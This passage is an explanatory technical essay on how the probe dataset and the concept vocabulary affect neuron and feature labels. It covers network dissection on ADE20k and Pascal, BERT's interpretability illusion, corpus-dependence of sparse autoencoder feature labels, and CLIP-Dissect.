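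|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.40 | 0.24 | horse |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.24 | pool table |
| 40 | 0.08 | 0.24 | pool table |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.24 | pool table |

With 20 or fewer horse pixels, "horse" could not be the label even if no other concept scored at all, because its IoU would not exceed the cutoff. The same ceiling on IoU keeps a rare concept from scoring well for any unit.

The real labels fit this explanation. Of the 69 units whose labels changed, 54 have a Pascal label from the twenty classes that the challenge's organisers collected their photographs to cover. Those classes are common in Pascal and often appear large in the picture. A unit that responds even moderately to buses or horses can match many of them in Pascal, while ADE20k may have too few for either to become the unit's label.

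Some units have the same label on both collections but very different scores. Unit 37 is a boat detector on both, with an IoU of 0.043 on ADE20k and 0.213 on Pascal. A slightly lower score on ADE20k would have left it without a label there. The five units with the labels "plane" and "airplane" average 0.057 on ADE20k and 0.183 on Pascal. For beds, paintings and tables, the scores are higher on ADE20k. An IoU therefore describes how well a unit matches a concept in one collection, and it's risky to compare scores from two collections as measures of how strongly a unit prefers a concept.

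A high base rate doesn't produce a label by itself, however. None of the 123 units has the label "dog" on either collection, even though Pascal contains many dogs. In another of the study's experiments, the researchers predicted the network's answers from the objects in each photograph. For the answer "corn field", "dog" was among the most important concepts on Pascal, along with "tire" and "sky", while the ADE20k list began with "field", "plant" and "sky".

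Some of the labels differ only because the two collections use different words for the same thing. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (2016) reports that a single annotator outlined the photographs, which helped keep object names consistent within the collection but could not make them match Pascal's. Bau and colleagues merged synonyms when they built Broden, but the tables of Ramaswamy and colleagues still contain "plane" and "airplane", "autobus" and "bus", and "railroad train" and "train". A program that compared the words would report changes where there are none, so someone has to decide which pairs mean the same thing.

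Differences in concept names don't explain all of the changes. Unit 257 is "tent" on ADE20k and "bus" on Pascal. ADE20k's label for buses, "autobus", was available, since two other units have it. Unit 257 was labelled "tent" instead, so its IoU with "autobus" was at most 0.042. The unit therefore matched ADE20k's buses poorly, perhaps because there were too few of them or because they looked different from those in Pascal.

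The study changed the photographs, the base rates and the vocabulary at once, so its results don't show how much each contributed. One could rename the concepts to match and then drop photographs until the base rates were equal. Any remaining differences in the labels would probably come from how the photographs look. With CLIP-Dissect, another labelling method, one can change the images while keeping the vocabulary fixed.

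### Can both labels be right?

Unit 239 might be polysemantic, responding to both pool tables and horses, in which case each collection would have revealed one of its concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this explanation on the 69 units whose labels changed. For each collection, they calculated the IoU of the label that the unit had received on the other one. Only seven units had an IoU above 0.04 for both labels on the same collection, so they concluded that polysemantic units were not the reason for the changes.

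| Unit | ADE20k label | IoU on ADE20k | IoU on Pascal | Pascal label | IoU on ADE20k | IoU on Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | 0.0 | horse | 0.011 | 0.171 |
| 183 | person | 0.041 | 0.003 | horse | 0.016 | 0.187 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | 0.005 | bus | 0.0 | 0.279 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | 0.006 | TV | 0.0 | 0.086 |
| 260 | flower | 0.082 | 0.064 | food | 0.033 | 0.069 |

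Only unit 260 in this table is one of the seven. On Pascal, "food" beats "flower" by just 0.005.

The check is weaker than it looks, because a score below 0.04 can have several causes. One is that the label doesn't exist in the other collection. In 27 of the 69 cases, the Pascal label is bus, airplane, TV, train or potted plant, and its score on ADE20k is always exactly 0.0. The program would return that score if ADE20k contained no region with that name, and ADE20k does seem to use other names for these things. The 0.0 for "bus" in the row for unit 257 is therefore probably not evidence about how the unit responds to buses. The relevant score would be the one for "autobus", which the study doesn't report for this unit.

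Rare concepts cause the same difficulty. Unit 446 scores 0.193 for "pool table" on ADE20k, which suggests it is one of the best pool-table detectors in the layer, but it scores only 0.006 on Pascal. The network is the same in both cases, so the most likely reason for the difference is that Pascal has hardly any pool tables. If so, unit 239's score of 0.0 for "pool table" on Pascal is not evidence that the unit doesn't respond to them.

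A score below the cutoff can still be evidence that a unit responds to a second concept. At the original τ, a random mask would average an IoU below 0.005. On ADE20k, unit 239 reaches 0.011 for "horse" and unit 183 reaches 0.016. If horses are rare in that dataset, as seems likely, the score expected by chance is far below 0.005. So both units probably respond to horses in ADE20k as well, and miss the label because the dataset has too few horses.

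Of the 69 units whose label changed, 32 have an IoU of at least 0.01 for the other label on the collection where that label was not chosen. That threshold is twice the highest average IoU a random mask could have, but passing it doesn't show that a unit is polysemantic. A unit that responds to grass would overlap with sheep more often than a random mask does, because the two occur together and the activation map is coarse. A unit that responds to road vehicles would explain both "car" and "bus".

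A unit may also respond to something that neither vocabulary has a name for, such as a flat surface at a certain angle. Its label from each collection is then the object that fits best. Comparing the two labels cannot rule this out, and it is plausible for some of the seven "pool table" units, since they have seven different Pascal labels.

A better test would combine both collections, set one $T_k$ for all the photographs, and directly compare the unit's activations on horses and on pool tables. The average activation over a concept's regions does not depend on how many regions there are, although it is less certain when there are few.

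### The same comparison with concept vectors

Ramaswamy and colleagues repeated the comparison for concept activation vectors. To make one, researchers start with a concept, such as "ceiling", rather than a unit, and train a linear classifier to tell from a layer's activations whether a photograph contains it. The classifier's weights form the concept's vector. Ramaswamy and colleagues did this for 32 common concepts, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, and measured the cosine similarity between each concept's two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

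The similarity was low, averaging 0.087 across the 32 values in the appendix. A figure gives the same average, but the text gives 0.078. The highest value was 0.267, for "ceiling", and the values for "rock", "sofa" and "plate" were slightly negative. Yet the vectors detected their concepts well within their own collections, with an average area under the ROC curve of 92.0% for ADE20k and 88.1% for Pascal, where guessing gives 50%.

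A layer with hundreds of units often has many directions that separate the same photographs about equally well, so two classifiers can agree on nearly every photograph and still have very different weights. A difference between the "sofa" vectors from the two collections therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the network represents sofas differently in each. Testing whether the ADE20k vector can detect sofas in Pascal would be more informative, but the study doesn't report that.

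Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, used the same two collections with another ResNet18 trained on Places365. They ranked concepts by their importance for each of 50 kinds of scene and measured how far the ranks moved, as a fraction of the list's length, when the collection changed. The average shift was 0.41 both for a standard method based on concept vectors and for a reference method that used human annotations, so errors in recognising the concepts cannot fully explain the shift.

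Piratla and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in how often concepts occur and to noise in the estimates. Their method accounts for the uncertainty of each estimate, and its average shift was 0.19. It is this stable partly because it gives almost no importance to rare or missing concepts. This supports the view that differences in concept frequency contribute to the disagreement, at least for explanations of scene classes. Network dissection has no comparable step, and it gives a missing concept a low score without indicating that the score is uncertain.

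### Which collection to use

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset whose distribution is similar to that of the network's training data. To see how similar their two collections were to the training data, they recorded the network's predictions on each collection. They then reset the network's final layer, which turns the activations into one of the 365 scene names, and retrained it on that collection to reproduce the predictions. The retrained layer matched 63.7% of the predictions on Pascal and 75.7% on ADE20k.

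A perfect match was possible, because the original final layer would have produced one. The researchers interpret the shortfall as a limit on how much of the network's behaviour a collection can explain, and they conclude that ADE20k is somewhat closer to Places365. For comparison, they repeated the test with a network that identifies bird species and a probe dataset similar to its training data, and the match was 89.3%.

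Some of the 12-percentage-point gap between ADE20k and Pascal could come from training-set size rather than similarity. If the researchers trained the new layer on 60% of each collection, as they did for their explanations, it had about 32 photographs per scene class in ADE20k and about 17 in Pascal, and a larger training set usually gives a better match. The check also concerns scene predictions, so it doesn't test whether "pool table" or "horse" is the better label for unit 239.

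Matching the probe dataset to the training images still makes sense for someone who wants to know what a unit does on the kind of image the network was built for. A label that depends on objects that rarely appear in such images isn't much use to them. But Ramaswamy and colleagues also say that an explanation holds only for images from the same distribution as the probe dataset. If people use the network on images unlike those it was trained on, this suggests that the probe dataset should resemble the images in use instead.

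The advice is difficult to follow because few large collections have suitable annotations. *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (2026) describes such annotation as costly and subjective. A segmentation model can replace the annotations, and a script in the later network dissection code, *dissect_all.sh*, uses one on Places images for several networks. These images match the training data of a network trained on Places. However, the vocabulary is limited to what the segmentation model can recognise, and the model's mistakes can affect the labels.

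Ramaswamy and colleagues used network dissection on one layer of one network, with one pair of collections, so neither 49% nor 56% can be taken as a general rate at which labels change. They say the lack of other probe datasets limited them to a single setting. Labels from two collections with similar photographs and names would probably agree more often.

The study also lacks a baseline for how many labels change by chance. If the researchers had split ADE20k into two random halves and labelled the units with each, some labels would presumably have differed, even with nearly the same kinds of photographs, base rates and names. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) later examined this kind of variation. A different sample of the same scenes might have changed the label of a unit like 305, where "waterfall" led "mountain" by only 0.008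 on ADE20k.

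## BERT neurons that seem to mean different things on different texts

Researchers label the units of language models much as they label those of image networks, but with texts instead of photographs. One of the most studied language models is BERT, which Google released in 2018. It turns a text into lists of numbers that capture some of its meaning. It learned to do this partly by filling in missing words in English Wikipedia and in BookCorpus, a large collection of novels. According to the survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), the output of each layer in BERT's base version has 768 neurons.

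To name one of these neurons, a researcher runs a collection of texts through the model and reads the ones that activate the neuron most. *DECODE* (2026) gives two examples. If the top texts contain "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", the label is mathematics, and if they contain "freind", "adress" and "recieve", it is typos. People used to do this reading, but language models now often do it. OpenAI researchers, for instance, had GPT-4 explain about 300,000 neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL.

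Reading only the top ten sentences has the same effect as setting a very strict activation quantile. Ten sentences are the top 0.1% of a corpus of 10,000 and the top 0.001% of a corpus of a million, so the threshold gets stricter as the corpus grows. The reader can also use any words for the label, because the procedure has no concept vocabulary. It doesn't compute IoU either, so it doesn't penalise a label that also fits thousands of sentences on which the neuron is inactive.

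### The same neurons on four corpora

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) repeated the procedure for the same neurons on four corpora. Two of these, Wikipedia and BookCorpus, are the kinds of text Google trained BERT on. The others were questions from Quora and QNLI, a benchmark that pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia articles.

The researchers studied neurons in BERT's final layer, using the 768 numbers the model computes there for a special marker at the start of each text. Other programs often use these numbers as a summary of the whole text. Each neuron has one activation per sentence, so the researchers could rank the sentences without first combining activations from separate words.

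Annotators looked for patterns in the sentences that most strongly activated each of 25 neurons, and found an average of 2.5 patterns per neuron. The average would be 1 if each neuron stood for one concept and the annotators recognised it in every corpus. The top sentences for neuron 221, for example, suggest different concepts on Quora, QNLI and BookCorpus.

Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because a neuron appears to encode a single, simple concept but in fact encodes something far more complex. They recommend testing a label on several datasets, since anyone who uses only one sees a clear pattern and has no reason to look further.

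The sample is small (25 of the final layer's 768 neurons), although a quick look at layers 2 and 7 gave similar results. The number of patterns also depends on when two descriptions count as the same. Deciding this was already difficult for image labels such as "car" and "bus", and it's probably harder with free descriptions. One person might describe ten sentences as "dates" and another as "historical events".

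### Why each corpus has its own pattern

Part of the explanation is that common corpora each cover only a narrow range of possible English sentences. Quora has few passages of dialogue, and novels have few definitions. When a corpus lacks the sentences that a neuron responds to most, other sentences fill the neuron's top ten, as pool tables replaced horses in the image example.

A label can also change when no concept is missing. Suppose a neuron's activation is a weighted sum of two properties of a sentence, how historical it is ($u_1$) and how medical it is ($u_2$):

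$$a = w_1 u_1 + w_2 u_2$$

Suppose too that the properties are independent and normally distributed in a corpus, with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. For sentences whose activation is $t$ standard deviations above the corpus average, property $i$ exceeds its own average by

$$\Delta_i = \frac{t\, w_i \sigma_i^2}{\sqrt{w_1^2\sigma_1^2 + w_2^2\sigma_2^2}}$$

on average. The standard deviation in the numerator is squared. If the weights are equal, a property that varies twice as much as the other is therefore four times as prominent in the top sentences.

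In the invented corpora below, both weights are 1 and $t$ is 3, a level that about 13 sentences in 10,000 exceed.

| Corpus | Spread of "historical" | Spread of "medical" | Excess of "historical" at the top | Excess of "medical" at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | 2 | 0.5 | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Health forum | 0.5 | 2 | 0.4 | 5.8 |

The neuron follows the same rule in both corpora, but someone who read only the sentences that activate it most would call it a history neuron on the encyclopedia and a medicine neuron on the forum.

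The geometry of BERT's embedding space makes these patterns look even tidier. An embedding is the list of 768 numbers that the model computes for a text, and these numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point. Each neuron is one axis of the space, and its top ten sentences are the ten points furthest along that axis. BERT gives similar embeddings to sentences with similar content, so the points form clusters. The cluster that reaches furthest along the axis is likely to supply most of the top ten, and those sentences will share a topic or style even if the neuron has little to do with either. If the points didn't form clusters, the top ten sentences would have little in common besides their position on the axis.

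The same should happen along most directions in the space, and Bolukbasi and colleagues report that the illusion also occurs with combinations of neurons. The random mixtures of AlexNet's units did much worse than the units themselves, but that comparison used IoU, which depends on more than a few top examples.

Annotators can also make mistakes, because people easily see patterns in ten unrelated sentences. These mistakes would raise the number of patterns counted per neuron, since an imaginary pattern in one corpus is unlikely to recur in another. The study included 29 random sets for comparison.

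### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues classify the concepts a direction can represent by how widely the match between activation and concept holds. The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of concept | Where the activation follows the concept | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | In all corpora | The activation rises with how negative a sentence is, on Quora as well as in novels. |
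| Dataset-level | Throughout one corpus, but not in others | On Quora, the activation rises with how medical a question is. In novels, medical sentences have ordinary activations. |
| Local | In one small region of the embedding space | The top ten sentences from a set of novels describe horses, but most other sentences about horses in those novels have ordinary activations. |

The top ten sentences from a single corpus can look the same in all three cases. To find out whether a concept is only local, a researcher has to collect many sentences by concept rather than by activation, for example sentences about horses, and check whether the neuron's activations on them are generally high. If they are, the researcher can use a second corpus to test whether the match also holds outside the first.

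The study found only tentative evidence for global concept directions, but BERT may still have general concepts. A direction may combine many neurons, so the model could represent negativity consistently even if no single neuron does.

Other language models do seem to have single neurons with a broad and stable meaning. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes one that responds to French text.

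### What a neuron with several patterns encodes

Bolukbasi and colleagues interpret such a neuron as encoding something more complex than any of its labels. The invented neuron that adds up historical and medical content fits this description. It follows the same rule on every corpus, and each label describes the part of that rule that is easiest to see in a particular corpus.

Another possibility is that the neuron is polysemantic. Besides the French neuron, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* shows one that activates on six unrelated word sequences, which probably share no single concept. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) inspected 50 randomly chosen neurons of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and found that they typically activated in several unrelated contexts. Polysemanticity is therefore a plausible explanation for BERT too, although BERT and Claude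 3 Sonnet differ greatly in size and purpose.

"Historical or medical" could be one complicated concept or two simple ones, and it isn't always clear which. One way to test the difference is with a sentence about the history of medicine. A neuron that adds up the two properties should be especially active on it, but one that responds to either property separately need not be.

Each label might also be true of its own corpus. Someone who uses BERT only to sort Quora questions can use the Quora label to predict which questions will activate the neuron, even if novels show a different pattern. On this view, the mistake is to drop the corpus from the label and say that the neuron "means" the concept. This is a claim about labels, so it is compatible with either account of the neuron. It suits dataset-level concepts better than local ones, because a local pattern doesn't hold beyond the top-activating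 sentences, even in its own corpus.

Ranking the sentences from all four corpora in a single list by activation would help decide between these readings. If the top sentences all came from one corpus, the labels from the other three would describe weaker responses. If several patterns appeared at similar activations, the neuron would more likely be polysemantic.

*NeuronScope* (2026) uses such a pooled corpus, combining chat conversations with web text, to explain neurons in three current open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B). It also counts the distinct concepts for each neuron. The proportion of chat to web text is still a choice, and it affects which examples rank among a neuron's top activations.

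### Can a narrow dataset isolate what a neuron does?

Other researchers have reported "knowledge neurons" in BERT that are tied to particular facts, such as which city is a country's capital. This seems hard to reconcile with the illusion. To find these neurons, the researchers used ParaRel, a collection of fill-in-the-blank sentences that express the same relation in many wordings. They calculated how much each neuron contributed to the correct answer and kept the neurons that contributed across wordings.

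One reply in online discussion of the two results was that the choice of dataset explains the difference, because ParaRel isolates relations in a way that other datasets don't. A Wikipedia sentence about Paris differs from its neighbours in length, topic, grammar and much else, so a neuron could be active on it for many reasons. If ten prompts for the capital of France have little else in common, a neuron that contributes to the answer in all ten probably has something to do with that fact. ParaRel is narrow, but its designers chose what to hold constant, as in a controlled experiment.

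The same discussion offered other explanations and described one as more plausible, that knowledge neurons are more specialised than the average neuron. The methods also differ, since a neuron can rank high on its contribution to an answer and low on its activation, or the reverse. The neurons are also of different types. Knowledge neurons lie inside BERT's layers, in a larger set of neurons between each layer's input and output, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues examined the output.

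The reply is a convincing argument for careful design, but it addresses a narrower question. Controlled sentences about capital cities can show that a neuron matters for that topic, but not that it does nothing else, because they cover no other topics. The same neuron could also be highly active on cookery scenes in novels, which only a broad corpus would reveal.

A designed dataset can also mislead researchers about the sentences it does contain. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal note, describes this problem for experiments that change part of a model and measure the average effect on a dataset. Suppose the change raises a measure by 10 on half of the sentences and has no effect on the rest. The average rises by 5, which looks like evidence that the change affects all the sentences.

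One could remove sentences until the effect is nearly the same on the rest. This is hard to do without it eventually looking like p-hacking (adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result), as a comment in the discussion of the note points out.

### Sparse autoencoder features on four corpora

Much recent work labels the features of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a long list. Only a few features are active on any piece of text, so researchers hope that each has a single meaning. Templeton and colleagues found features to be more specific than neurons on average. If each feature has one meaning, its label should depend less on the corpus than a neuron's label does.

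Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) came closest to repeating the BERT test in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They labelled features from two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, on four corpora: the Pile, a mixed collection also used to train the autoencoders; C4 (cleaned web text); Wikipedia; and computer code from GitHub. They used 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) from each corpus. For each feature and corpus, the language model Gemini Flash wrote a label of one or two sentences based on up to ten of the sequences that activated the feature most strongly.

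A feature's activation is exactly zero on most text, and the researchers counted a feature as active only if its activation exceeded a fixed value somewhere in the corpus. Features could therefore go unlabeled, unlike the BERT neurons, which always have ten top-activating examples. The table shows how many Pythia features were active on each corpus and an average score for their labels.

| Corpus | Active features | Average detection score |
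|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 258 | 0.655 |
| C4 | 236 | 0.673 |
| Wikipedia | 215 | 0.671 |
| GitHub code | 223 | 0.688 |

Only 190 of the 258 features were active on all four corpora, so about a quarter had no activating examples in at least one of them. A single example was enough for a feature to get a label, and only 121 features had ten activating examples in every corpus.

The detection score measures how well a language model can use a label to predict which sequences in a set activate the feature. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, so these labels were only modestly accurate even on the corpora they came from.

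Individual features often scored well on one corpus and badly on another. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in the scores that comes from consistent differences between features. It is 1 if every feature keeps its score from corpus to corpus and near 0 if a feature's scores on different corpora are unrelated. For detection scores, the correlation was 0.15 on Pythia and 0.41 on Apertus, and the researchers count anything below 0.5 as poor.

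They add that some of this disagreement may be legitimate, because a feature can be specific to one domain, such as code. But agreement was also poor between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text, and they attribute that to measurement noise. Their other results support this explanation. Using only the Pile, they drew ten sequences at random from each feature's top 100 and repeated this five times. The intraclass correlation for detection was 0.18 on Pythia and 0.07 on Apertus. New examples from the same corpus therefore changed the scores at least about as much as a new corpus did, so the disagreement between corpora is weak evidence that the features mean different things on different text.

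Another of their scores, simulation, calls for even more caution. This score is the correlation between actual activations and a language model's predictions of them. On Pythia, the average over all features ranged from −0.12 in one draw to 0.52 in another. With more than 200 features, chance differences between independent draws should move the average by only a few hundredths, so something besides the choice of examples probably differed between the draws.

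The study also compared the labels, using a program that turns each one into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are, with a maximum of 1.

| What changed | Similarity of labels, Pythia | Similarity of labels, Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| Only the wording, with the meaning kept | 0.942 | 0.949 |
| The examples, within one corpus | 0.892 | 0.878 |
| The model that wrote the label | 0.853 | 0.841 |
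| The corpus | 0.840 | 0.824 |

Labels from two corpora differed more than labels from two draws of the same corpus, so the corpus seems to have some effect. That effect was only slightly larger than the effect of giving the same examples to a different language model. A similarity of 0.84 is also hard to interpret without the score for two unrelated features, because programs of this type often give high scores to any two short descriptions. We can't tell from the table how many features changed in meaning rather than wording.

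Van der Ben and colleagues wrote and scored a separate label for each corpus, so their results don't show whether a label from one corpus holds on another. It is therefore still unclear whether the illusion occurs for sparse autoencoder features. A more direct test would use a label written from the Pile to predict activations on GitHub code.

The training corpus also affects which features an autoencoder learns, before any labelling starts. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares an autoencoder trained on chat conversations with one trained on the Pile, and each works better on the kind of text it was trained on.

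### Labels that come with their corpus

Neuronpedia, a website that publishes labels for features of many models, names the corpus behind each feature page. Its page for feature 8585, from layer 8 of GPT2-Small, lists 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The feature is active on 0.077% of tokens, or about 2,400 of 3.1 million if that figure refers to these passages.

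The page has two labels for the feature. GPT-3.5 Turbo's label describes a level above which something changes or happens, and GPT-4o mini's is "occurrences of the term 'threshold.'"

On ordinary web pages, the two labels may be almost equally accurate, because writers there often use "threshold" for this kind of level. BookCorpus would probably show a difference between them, because someone who pauses on the threshold in a novel is usually standing in a doorway. The second label implies that the feature is active there, and the first implies that it isn't. The predictions are reversed for a sentence about a cutoff that doesn't use the word "threshold".

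Researchers can also test a label by writing new text that fits it and checking whether the feature responds. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes two features whose labels failed this test. Neuronpedia's label for feature 1943 was about instructions for web development, but text written to match it did not activate the feature, while text about the programming language Dart did. The label for feature 31936 was third-person singular verbs, but the feature responded only to the word "Hates" in film titles. Because "Hates" is such a verb, the label fit the examples, and researchers could only find that it was too broad by testing other text.

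Short labels can also hide differences in context. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reanalyses 722 features that people labelled by hand and finds only 235 different labels. The most common, "plural nouns", applies to 101 features. In their notes, the annotators distinguished some of these by context, such as plural nouns in algebra or in scientific writing. An algebra-specific feature and a general one would look the same on a corpus of algebra textbooks, but the algebra-specific one might have no examples in a corpus of novels.

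Some current procedures use weaker activations as well as the strongest ones. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the model that writes a label is given up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the nonzero activations, and a different model tests the label on separate articles. This makes it harder for a local pattern among the strongest activations to determine the label. But if both sets of articles come from the same source, the test doesn't show whether the label holds for other kinds of text.

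*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) tries to avoid example texts by generating a label from the feature's direction. But its data include Neuronpedia's explanations, which language models wrote from examples in particular corpora, so those corpora may still influence the new labels.

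## Choosing images and vocabulary separately in CLIP-Dissect

Network dissection can score a concept only on images in which someone has marked where it appears. Adding "kayak" to the vocabulary would require annotators to outline the kayaks in every probe image, and adding an image would require them to outline everything in it that the vocabulary names. Each annotated dataset therefore comes with its own vocabulary, which is why the comparison of ADE20k and Pascal changed both the images and the vocabulary at once.

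*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) replaced the outlines with ratings from CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. The images therefore need no annotation, and any list of words can serve as the vocabulary. The paper's code repository has separate settings for the probe dataset and the vocabulary, which is a text file with one concept per line.

### How the method works

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image network and a text network, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. OpenAI trained the two together on images with accompanying texts, so that an image's embedding is more similar to that of its own text than to those of other images' texts. The cosine similarity between the two embeddings can then be used to rate how well any image and text match, even if the pair never occurred in training.

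CLIP-Dissect first uses CLIP to score how well every probe image matches every word. With 50,000 images and 20,000 words, this gives a billion scores. The program then runs the same images through the network under study and records one activation per unit and image. In a convolutional layer, this is the average over the unit's activation map, so the location of the response within the image is lost.

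Finally, CLIP-Dissect compares each unit's activations with each word's ratings and labels the unit with the best-matching word. If the images that most activate a unit also get high ratings from CLIP for "heron", then "heron" is a strong candidate.

### What happens to the threshold

There are many ways to compare activations with ratings. Oikarinen and Weng prefer a function called SoftWPMI, short for soft weighted pointwise mutual information. It first converts CLIP's ratings of an image $x$ into probabilities $p(t \mid x)$ that add up to 1 over all words $t$ in the vocabulary. The score of word $t$ for unit $k$ is then

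$$\mathrm{score}_k(t) = \sum_x \log\bigl(1 - w_k(x) + w_k(x)\,p(t \mid x)\bigr) - \log \bar p(t)$$

The weight $w_k(x)$ is an assumed probability that the image shows the unit's concept, and it depends only on the image's rank by activation. The weights fall linearly from 0.998 for the image that activates the unit most to 0.97 for the 100th image. All other images have a weight of 0, so they don't affect the sum.

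The last term corrects for words that fit everything. The program calculates how well the word fits the top images of each unit in the layer, and $\bar p(t)$ is the average over these units. A word like "photo" might fit the top images of every unit, so fitting those of unit $k$ does not raise its score. As a result, a unit's label depends partly on the other units in its layer.

The formula gives an image with a weight of 0.998 much more influence than one with a weight of 0.97. With 20,000 words, $p(t \mid x)$ is tiny for nearly every word, so the number inside the logarithm is mostly $1 - w_k(x)$, which is 0.002 for the first image and 0.03 for the 100th. Suppose that CLIP gives a fitting word a probability of 0.0002 and an average word 0.00005. The first image then adds about 0.07 to the fitting word's lead over the average word, and the 100th adds only 0.005, roughly a fifteenth as much.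 By the same calculation, the ten strongest images have about a third of the total influence.

CLIP-Dissect still has a hard cutoff at the 100th image, but it matters less than the one in network dissection because the images near it have so little influence. The cutoff is also based on rank rather than activation value, so it gets stricter as the collection grows, as does a cutoff at the top ten sentences for a BERT neuron. If the images that a unit responds to most are missing from the collection, the next best ones get their weights.

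Oikarinen and Weng also looked at random images from further down the ranking. The labels tended to match the top 0.1% of images quite well, but many images in the top 1% and 5% were only slightly related to the labels. Colour labels matched these images better than object labels did. Matches weakened in much the same way in network dissection as the quantile τ grew, although in CLIP-Dissect part of the reason may be that the collection had few images of any one object.

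### Changing the images

Oikarinen and Weng tested the labels on units whose correct label is known. The final layer of a classifier has one unit per class, trained to respond to that class, so the class name should be the label. Their main test used the 1,000 final-layer units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

When the vocabulary was the list of 1,000 class names, CLIP-Dissect measured accuracy as the share of units that received exactly the right class name. It also labelled the units with the 20,000 most common English words. Many class names are not among those words, so for this vocabulary it used a separate language model, mpnet, to measure how similar in meaning each label was to the correct class name. A similarity of 1 means that the label and the class name are the same.

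| Probe dataset | Accuracy with class names | Class name among the five best | Similarity with 20,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, training images | 46.2% | 79.4% | 0.366 |
| Broden | 70.5% | 90.0% | 0.395 |
| ImageNet, validation images | 95.0% | 98.9% | 0.526 |
| ImageNet and Broden together | 95.4% | 99.0% | 0.523 |

The figures for the five best names come from a later run stored in *CLIP-Dissect*. The accuracies in that run differed from the published ones by up to half a percentage point, so the small difference between the last two rows means little.

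The words are the same within each column, so the images alone account for the differences. With CIFAR-100, more than half of the units got the wrong name, though the right one often ranked only slightly lower. This agrees with Ramaswamy and colleagues' advice to use images similar to the training data. But CIFAR-100 images differ from ImageNet's in resolution as well as subject. They are only 32 by 32 pixels, and the test doesn't show how much of the drop in accuracy is due to blur.

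Adding Broden to ImageNet lowered accuracy very little, while replacing ImageNet with Broden lowered it by about 25 percentage points. That makes sense if only the top 100 images count, because extra images that don't activate a unit strongly never reach its top 100. Someone who is unsure which collection to use can therefore often combine them. Relying on the top images also makes the result less sensitive to base rates than IoU is, at least as long as each concept has enough images to fill the highest ranks. The ImageNet validation set has 50 images per class, so even a perfect unit has at least 50 images of other things in its top 100, but these have less than a quarter of the total influence on the label.

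### Changing the vocabulary

Oikarinen and Weng then kept the ImageNet validation images and changed the word list.

| Vocabulary | Similarity to the class name |
|---|---|
| Broden's concepts | 0.420 |
| 3,000 common English words | 0.416 |
| 10,000 common English words | 0.470 |
| 20,000 common English words | 0.526 |
| The 1,000 ImageNet class names | 0.946 |

Longer lists of common words gave better labels, presumably because they more often included a word close to the class name. But Broden's roughly 1,200 concepts did as well as 3,000 common words, and the list of class names did better than a list twenty times as long.

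Researchers can also add words to a vocabulary one at a time. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) describes a unit that seems to respond to shops. ADE20k has no label for shops, so the search returned related concepts such as "trader name". The researchers added the missing words, used a segmentation model to mark the matching regions in the images, and searched again. A badly chosen word does no harm, because it won't be selected if existing concepts match the unit better. Unlike CLIP-Dissect, this approach records where in the image the unit responds.

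### Which choice matters more?

Changing the vocabulary moved the result by 0.53 on the shared similarity scale, while changing the images moved it by 0.16. But most of the vocabulary's effect comes from the list of class names, which is practically a list of the correct labels, and no such list exists for hidden units. Switching between 3,000 and 20,000 common words moved the result by only 0.11, somewhat less than switching between CIFAR-100 and ImageNet images.

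I don't think these numbers show whether images or vocabulary matter more in general. CIFAR-100 is an unusually poor match for the network, and a slightly better collection would have made the choice of images look less important. The smaller word lists were also tested only with ImageNet images, so it's unclear whether a better list helps as much when the images match the network poorly.

The comparison function can matter as much as the choice of images or vocabulary. With ImageNet images and class names, plain cosine similarity between activations and ratings gave 15.9% accuracy, against 95.0% for SoftWPMI. A version with a hard cutoff, which counts the top 28 images equally, reached 87.0%. The gap was wider on CIFAR-100, where the hard version reached 23.8% and the soft version 46.2%, but with 20,000 words and ImageNet images the hard version was very slightly ahead. The two versions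 also differ in other settings, so the softer cutoff may not fully explain the gaps.

Oikarinen and Weng roughly compared CLIP-Dissect with network dissection by labelling the final units of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, giving both methods Broden's images and concepts. Of the 267 units whose class name is in Broden, CLIP-Dissect labelled 58% correctly and network dissection 44%. That is a large difference for a change of method alone, especially since only network dissection had the human annotations.

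### "Chevrolet" or "car"?

A unit's label can depend on the vocabulary. For unit 453 in the last convolutional layer of the same ResNet-18, CLIP-Dissect gives the label "chevrolet" with the 20,000 words, and network dissection gives "car" with Broden's concepts. Broden's annotators outlined cars without recording the make, so "chevrolet" wasn't available to network dissection. Unit 453 may be the unit that Ramaswamy and colleagues call 454, a car detector on both of their collections, since the CLIP-Dissect code counts units from zero.

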